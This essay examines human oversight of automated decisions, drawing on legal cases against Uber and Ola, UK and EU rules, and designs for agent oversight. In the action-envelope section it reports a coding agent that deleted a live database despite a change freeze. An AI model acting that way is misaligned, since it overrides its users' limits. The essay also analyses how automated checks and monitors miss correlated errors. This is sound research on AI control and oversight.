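Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect fraud by drivers. It closed the accounts of four drivers and said two members of its risk team had made the final decision in each case. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and based its decision on the conversation. The fourth driver had an interview before Uber closed the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened,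 according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case.

The three drivers also won the right to an explanation, as did drivers for Ola, a rival company that gave each driver a "fraud probability score". A lower court had found in 2021 that Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings were automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, a statement by the drivers' union, ADCU. That ruling was the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to have the logic of such a decision explained (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). On appeal, both companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The appeal court thought it disproportionate to withhold everything when drivers faced unexplained dismissals and penalties, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who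 advised the drivers' side.

The fourth driver got no explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver may have just as much need to know how the algorithm works when a person closes the account on its advice. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the same provision more broadly, granting a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch interpretation, a company that adds a real human reviewer gives people a fairer hearing but may tell them less about how the algorithm works.

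### Britain's change to permission with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but later replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

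An organisation can now generally let a machine make significant decisions about people if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using their data. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Organisations also can't use a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved purpose that would spare them from weighing the effects on people's rights, as the legal basis for an automated decision.

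The change matters more to a lender than to a benefits office, because national law could already authorise the office to raise debts automatically. In both places, a person now reviews a decision only after it has been made, and only if somebody asks. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If the same share of claimants challenged their debts, a person would look at 20 of the day's 400 cases, and these would not necessarily be the cases of the 20 claimants who owed nothing.

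The safeguards apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", so British law still has to distinguish a real reviewer from a token one. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March, gives five tests for meaningful involvement. The table applies them to a caseworker who has 72 seconds for each debt.

| The reviewer should | The caseworker |
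|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Passes, if the letter waits for approval |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Passes |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Passes on paper |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Depends on the office |
| Take into account the relevant data and factors | Fails for most files |

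The reviewer should meet the tests every time, so spot checks are not enough. If the caseworker reads 80 files properly in a day and approves the other 320 unread, the office has made 320 solely automated decisions, even though the caseworker clicked the same button for all 400. Under the draft, organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved. People who only design the system or type in the data do not count as reviewers.

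The draft is less clear about fixed rules. A shop that decides which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its payment system only applies it. Robodebt's income averaging drew a conclusion about what a particular person had earned, and the ICO treats evaluating personal information as the mark of a decision. But an agency might still argue that averaging only applied a simple rule that officials had chosen in advance. It would help if the final guidance said that applying a rule as simple as a division counts as a decision when it evaluates personal information. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026).

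The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants stronger rules, but its proposals are not law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also complains that powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, though those organisations are often worse placed to spot the risks. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, reports that the committee said the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and enough time to do so.

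### The EU AI Act's stop button

Article 22 begins with the person whom a decision affects, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 begins with the machine. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that help to decide on hiring, credit and public benefits, and it applies even when a person has the final say. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

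- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that deploy such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

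The words "in a safe state" matter for systems that are dangerous to stop abruptly. The Act is one of the few instruments in Perez's survey with a binding stopping requirement, but Article 14 does not specify how quickly the stop must work or what evidence should lead someone to use it. An office could provide a working stop button and still give its overseer 400 files a day to review, although it would then be hard to argue that the overseer had the support the Act requires.

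The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest. A company can make its staff aware of the bias with an hour's training, but that may not change what they do. In the European Commission's own experiment, professionals who had been warned that an AI might lead them to discriminate still discriminated when they used it.

The final Act fills part of the gap that Metikoš identified. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions, including those a person made based on the AI's output. But according to its preamble, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, though Article 22 could still apply.

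Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. After amendments that year, most global companies have until December 2027 to comply, according to McClune (2026) in *AI’s human in the loop means you*. McClune complains that nobody has explained exactly how to do so.

### A human decision for platform workers

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

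The right to an explanation covers decisions that software supported as well as those it made, so it still applies when a manager signs off on the decision. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software. Platforms must employ enough of them and give them the power to override it, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Nevada's referees had no such protection and would have faced an investigation whenever they disagreed with a draft ruling.

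Even so, the directive does not specify how much thought a person must give a decision. Uber's two reviewers formally had the final say, and a platform could meet the literal requirement by giving its reviewers the same formal role. National courts will probably have to examine what the reviewers actually did, as the Amsterdam judges did in 2023.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

The legal scholars and regulators who worry about token reviewers mostly want better ones. Ben Green thinks the problem is deeper. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm:

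1. A policy allows an agency to use an algorithm that would be too risky on its own, as long as a person oversees it.
2. People cannot reliably do the overseeing that the policy expects of them.
3. The algorithm therefore remains about as risky as it was.
4. The policy still reassures the public, and gives the agency and its supplier somebody else to blame.

A rule meant to restrain flawed systems thus makes them easier to adopt, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

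Good evidence supports the second step when the work is frequent and dull. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. But the step does not hold for everyone. The call workers in Allegheny County more than halved the racial gap that their algorithm would have produced, so some people can do some kinds of oversight. An agency can find out which kind of reviewer it has only by checking.

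The fourth step is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done otherwise. Uber's case supports it, since the two reviewers satisfied a court in 2021 even though the company later failed to show that they had done much. Robodebt is evidence against it, because officials openly removed the human element and still easily got the scheme approved. Abolishing oversight rules would therefore not necessarily make governments more careful.

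Unlike Huq, Green does not want machines to decide alone, however well calibrated they are. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

### Making the rules testable

One reply to Green is that the law can require the same kind of evidence for systems already in use. The Amsterdam appeal shows how this might work. The court wanted to know what Uber's reviewers had done, and the company could not show it. The records the ICO asks for in its draft would make that question easier to answer.

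Some of the tests are simple. If the benefits office knows from past appeals that about 5 per cent of its flagged debts are mistaken, a caseworker who has approved 10,000 in a row has let through about 500 mistaken ones. That review is not meaningful, even if the caseworker has been trained. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence of poor review when the program is nearly always right. In that case the office could plant known mistakes among the files, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many the caseworkers catch. This would not show how they would handle a mistake that nobody had thought to plant.

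The reply to Green's complaint about false reassurance succeeds only if somebody sets a standard and enforces it. None of these laws specifies what share of mistakes a reviewer has to catch. If they required 90 per cent, many existing arrangements would fail, and organisations would have to redesign them or admit that the machine was deciding. That would answer the complaint, but it stands if regulators accept any rate, however low.

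Evidence on compliance is patchy but not encouraging. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to give a national rate, but an employer who doesn't know the rules apply is unlikely to be following them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

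A court ruling does not guarantee compliance. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to obey the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, almost €825 million, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, the CNIL, which had worked with the Dutch authority. The Dutch authority found that no human had been involved when Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. It treated even a temporary suspension as a significant decision, because a driver without an account has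 no income from the app.

Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent removal. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, and the fine came at least four years later, too late to give any of those drivers a chance to object. It may still persuade other companies that employing a human reviewer costs less than being fined.

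In another case against Uber, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a summons in a Dutch collective action, alleges that the company breaks Article 22 whenever its software sets the pay for a ride or chooses which driver to offer it to. The foundation's economists provisionally estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in their Dutch data earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No single offer costs a driver much, but together the offers determine what the driver earns. If the court agrees with the foundation and finds that no exception applies, Uber could not realistically comply by having reviewers approve each offer while a passenger waits. It would have to change how its software sets pay and allocates rides.

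## Designs that give people a usable chance to intervene

A law can require a reviewer with time and authority, but someone still has to organise the work so that the reviewer has both. The four-premise argument does not apply to systems deliberately built with usable points of intervention. Engineers and regulators have tried several ways of providing these. Most either save people's attention for the decisions that matter or slow the machine down, and all have drawbacks.

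### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent that asks permission for every command uses up its user's attention on trivial requests. It can instead write a plan, wait for the user to approve or change it, and then carry out all the steps. The user then has only one decision to make, before the agent has done anything.

Approving a plan gives the user control only if the agent follows the plan and the user can spot a flaw in it. Agents can depart from their plans, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

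Spotting flaws is also hard. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider a "what if" question about changing a step, some did both and the rest did neither. Those who only identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. The difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group, so the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than none. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" question as the more helpful of the two.

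Which decisions reach a person may matter more than how many do. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven levels of human involvement in a system that takes a machine-learning question through 23 stages, from defining the topic to finishing the paper. They tested each level on the same ten topics and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting 5 or more as an acceptance. Some runs produced no valid paper, usually because the experiments gave no usable results.

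| Level | Where a person steps in | Valid papers out of 10 | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | Six important points, before and after the experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
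| Pre-Experiment | Three points before the experiment | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Three points after the experiment | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted human involvement works better than either full autonomy or approval of every stage. They report acceptances as a share of valid papers, which gives CoPilot 87.5 per cent and Step-by-Step 50 per cent. Out of all ten topics, CoPilot had seven papers accepted and Step-by-Step had five. Results also vary a lot between runs. When the team ran the fully automatic version three times on each topic and kept the best paper, the mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62 without any human help.

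Scripts, rather than live people, supplied the expert guidance in the comparison, and they mostly approved the work at the extra stages in Step-by-Step. Scripts don't tire, so approval fatigue cannot explain why Step-by-Step scored lower than CoPilot. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about where expert advice improves a research project, but none about whether a busy expert would still be paying attention at the sixth request.

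The system can also determine when to pause for approval. A feature called SmartPause pauses the system when its estimated uncertainty is high, and adapts by pausing less often at stages where the person usually approves. This saves attention if the person considered those approvals, but if they were approving without reading, the system would gradually stop requesting their approval.

### Limits set in advance

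Some actions can't wait for approval. A program defending a network, for example, may have to block an attacker within seconds. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that an accountable person define an *action envelope* beforehand, a class of actions that the machine may take without waiting for approval because someone can reverse them soon enough. People can halt the machine while it runs, and they audit a sample of its actions afterwards. The machine must wait for approval to take any other action, or can't take it at all.

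Ghanem would base a program's freedom to act on how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Reversibility matters most. For example, a program may block an internet address without asking if the block expires automatically, but it may disconnect a live server without asking only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. Only people may change the limits on what the program may do without asking.

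An envelope needs more than instructions. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 although its user had declared a freeze on changes. A stored snapshot made the data recoverable, and the vendor then separated development data from live data. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes enforcing limits in the software that passes requests between agents and tools, so that safety doesn't depend on an agent's restraint. The paper's prototype shows that the mechanism can run, but not that people would choose sensible limits.

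In the hypothetical benefits office, an envelope might let the program query employers and draft letters but never start a deduction. It would also need a limit on totals, since small actions add up, as Knight Capital's trades did. Nobody has shown that this arrangement catches more mistakes than individual approvals. Ghanem predicts that it would at high volume, but only as a hypothesis to test. The arrangement's main weakness is that whoever sets the limits must foresee which actions will be harmless.

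### Slowing the process down

A machine can also work quickly most of the time and stop where a person's judgement would make the most difference. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, call this *deliberate pacing*. They distinguish a project's speed (its output per unit of time) from its pace (how that speed is distributed over time).

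Suppose an agent chooses an outside code library and then writes several components and tests that depend on it. A developer reviewing the finished work may see that the library was a bad choice, but by then replacing it means redoing much of the work. A pause just before the choice would have taken a few minutes, while a much earlier one might have been useless because nobody yet knew what the library had to do. Reichel and colleagues draw on 20 sources about slowing down software development, most of which assume that developers write the code themselves. They have not yet tested the idea with agents.

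Stock exchanges have used forced pauses for much longer. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. During the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, the market did not fall far enough to trigger them. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor began an automated sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 that afternoon. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster.

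At 28 seconds past 2.45, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. But many individual shares were still collapsing, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from what the shares had been worth moments before. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. Five seconds is too short for anyone to understand a crash, so the pause probably helped by letting buyers' orders catch up.

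Regulators added five-minute pauses for individual shares in June 2010. From 2013 they replaced these with price bands, which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. They also tightened the market-wide rules. Except late in the day, trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Unlike most of the AI rules that Perez surveyed, these rules specify what triggers a stop, how long it lasts and when activity may resume.

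The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. But nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts, and on three of the four days the index closed lower than when trading stopped.

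Critics argue that an approaching halt speeds up selling, because traders who fear being unable to sell later will rush to sell now. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this *magnet effect* in 1994. One example comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that paused trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. After the pause, it took about two minutes to reach 7 per cent. Regulators suspended the rule from the following day.

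China's two thresholds were so close together that, after the first pause, traders had an unusually strong reason to hurry to trade before the second. The American working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, but three of those four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. In a 2019 study of pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath reported that pauses helped traders find accurate prices but increased volatility afterwards. A pause can therefore be useful even if it doesn't calm the market, and its designers have to consider how people will behave just before it starts.

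### Judging before seeing the answer

People can wait out a pause without thinking about the decision. *Cognitive forcing* designs are meant to make them think, for example by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's output.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs online, with 199 participants in the final analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. One forcing design made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

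| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing its suggestions. Across all questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between forcing and explanations. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might choose a worse one.

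Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of the benefits office's 400 daily files would total three hours and 20 minutes, although the caseworker could read the file while waiting. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice from the start than when they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

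Later results are mixed. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. This did not solve the problem of overreliance, and people relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first, perhaps because the extra step had felt like too much effort. The paper suggests forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident, which would save effort but would not help when the AI is confident but wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three designs meant to make people think for themselves failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

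The benefits office could save time by asking caseworkers for an independent judgement on only one file in ten. At six minutes each, those 40 files would take four hours. The office would learn how often caseworkers disagree with the program when they haven't seen its answer, but this wouldn't directly protect the other 360 claimants.

### Brief and partial takeovers

Stopping a whole system is often such a nuisance that people put up with its mistakes. Herrmann cites emergency braking in lorries, which sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the system off at junctions and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends it briefly, with a signal when it comes back on.

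Herrmann uses *intervenability* for systems whose controls let people make a range of such temporary changes. In the benefits office, a caseworker might hold one letter, correct the income figure in one case, or raise the threshold for seasonal workers until the harvest ends. The screen would show which changes were in force, who was in control and how to undo them. Staff would record why they stepped in. If they kept making the same change, the office would know the program itself needed changing.

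Automatic resumption is safe only if the system's normal behaviour is safer than staying paused. That is usually true of emergency braking. But if a hold on a debt letter expires while the caseworker is off sick, the claimant receives a demand that somebody had already doubted. The office would do better to keep the hold until a person lifts it.

Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. Laboratory tests are also difficult, because people intervene in response to rare problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. Separate features, such as a temporary override on a heating system, are familiar, but they show only that people can use one simple control at a time.

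### Replacing approvals with automated checks

If people are poor at approving actions, an organisation might get better results by giving the job to another program. Anthropic did this after its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Supporters can argue that this change gives users more control, because the program lets through fewer actions that they would reject on reflection.

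An automated check moves the decision about what counts as dangerous from the user to whoever builds the check, and the user no longer considers the action at all. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks alongside human review, for properties that don't require judgement. For instance, a program can check whether a command deletes files, but it may not be able to determine whether the user still needs them.

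A check can also share the weaknesses of the system it is checking. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its tasks, and a checker misses 10 per cent of mistakes from other sources. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of tasks will contain a mistake that gets through. But if the checker comes from the same family of models and misses 40 per cent of this agent's mistakes, the figure is 4 per cent. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

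*ρ* = share of tasks with a mistake that gets through ÷ (agent's error rate × checker's miss rate on other mistakes)

Here *ρ* is 4, whereas a value of 1 would mean the two fail independently. Ghanem cites an experiment by Javier Ron and colleagues in which 48 programs written by coding agents often failed on the same inputs. Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped but did not remove the shared errors.

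Even an independent check can test the wrong thing. In one of AutoResearchClaw's fully automatic runs, all eight methods compared produced results of zero. The paper passed the check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements, but they could not answer the research question. Ghanem therefore has people decide what the system should achieve, even where machines do most of the checking.

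The two sides mean different things by control. A good automated check can make a system track people's reasons better but also make it harder to trace the result to someone who understands the check. Users who stop approving actions themselves keep more say over what the system does if they can see what the check blocked, change its rules and have doubtful cases sent to a person.

### The people around the system

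All these designs concern a person and a machine, but a reviewer also learns from other people. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Banks draws on research showing that professionals in fields such as radiology, policing and law develop expertise through their dealings with others. A confident score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague, and both would then learn less about when to doubt the score.

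In the benefits office, a caseworker who sees one mistaken debt against a fruit picker may treat it as a fluke. Three caseworkers who compare notes may realise that the program misreads seasonal pay, and a developer who hears from them can correct the error for everyone. This is plausible, but Banks offers a theory and does not test whether offices with closer working relationships catch more errors. Caseworkers with a target of 400 files a day also don't have time for such conversations.

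Reviewers also need protection to speak up. Herrmann expects many employees to reject a machine's result only if their organisation backs them. Mitchell and colleagues would separate reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval and stop judging reviewers by output. They also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent, but warn that managers could use the data to judge staff, and reviewers might then try harder to look diligent than to find mistakes.

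Someone with the power to change the system must also act on what reviewers find. The department behind Robodebt kept averaging people's incomes after tribunal members rejected the method.
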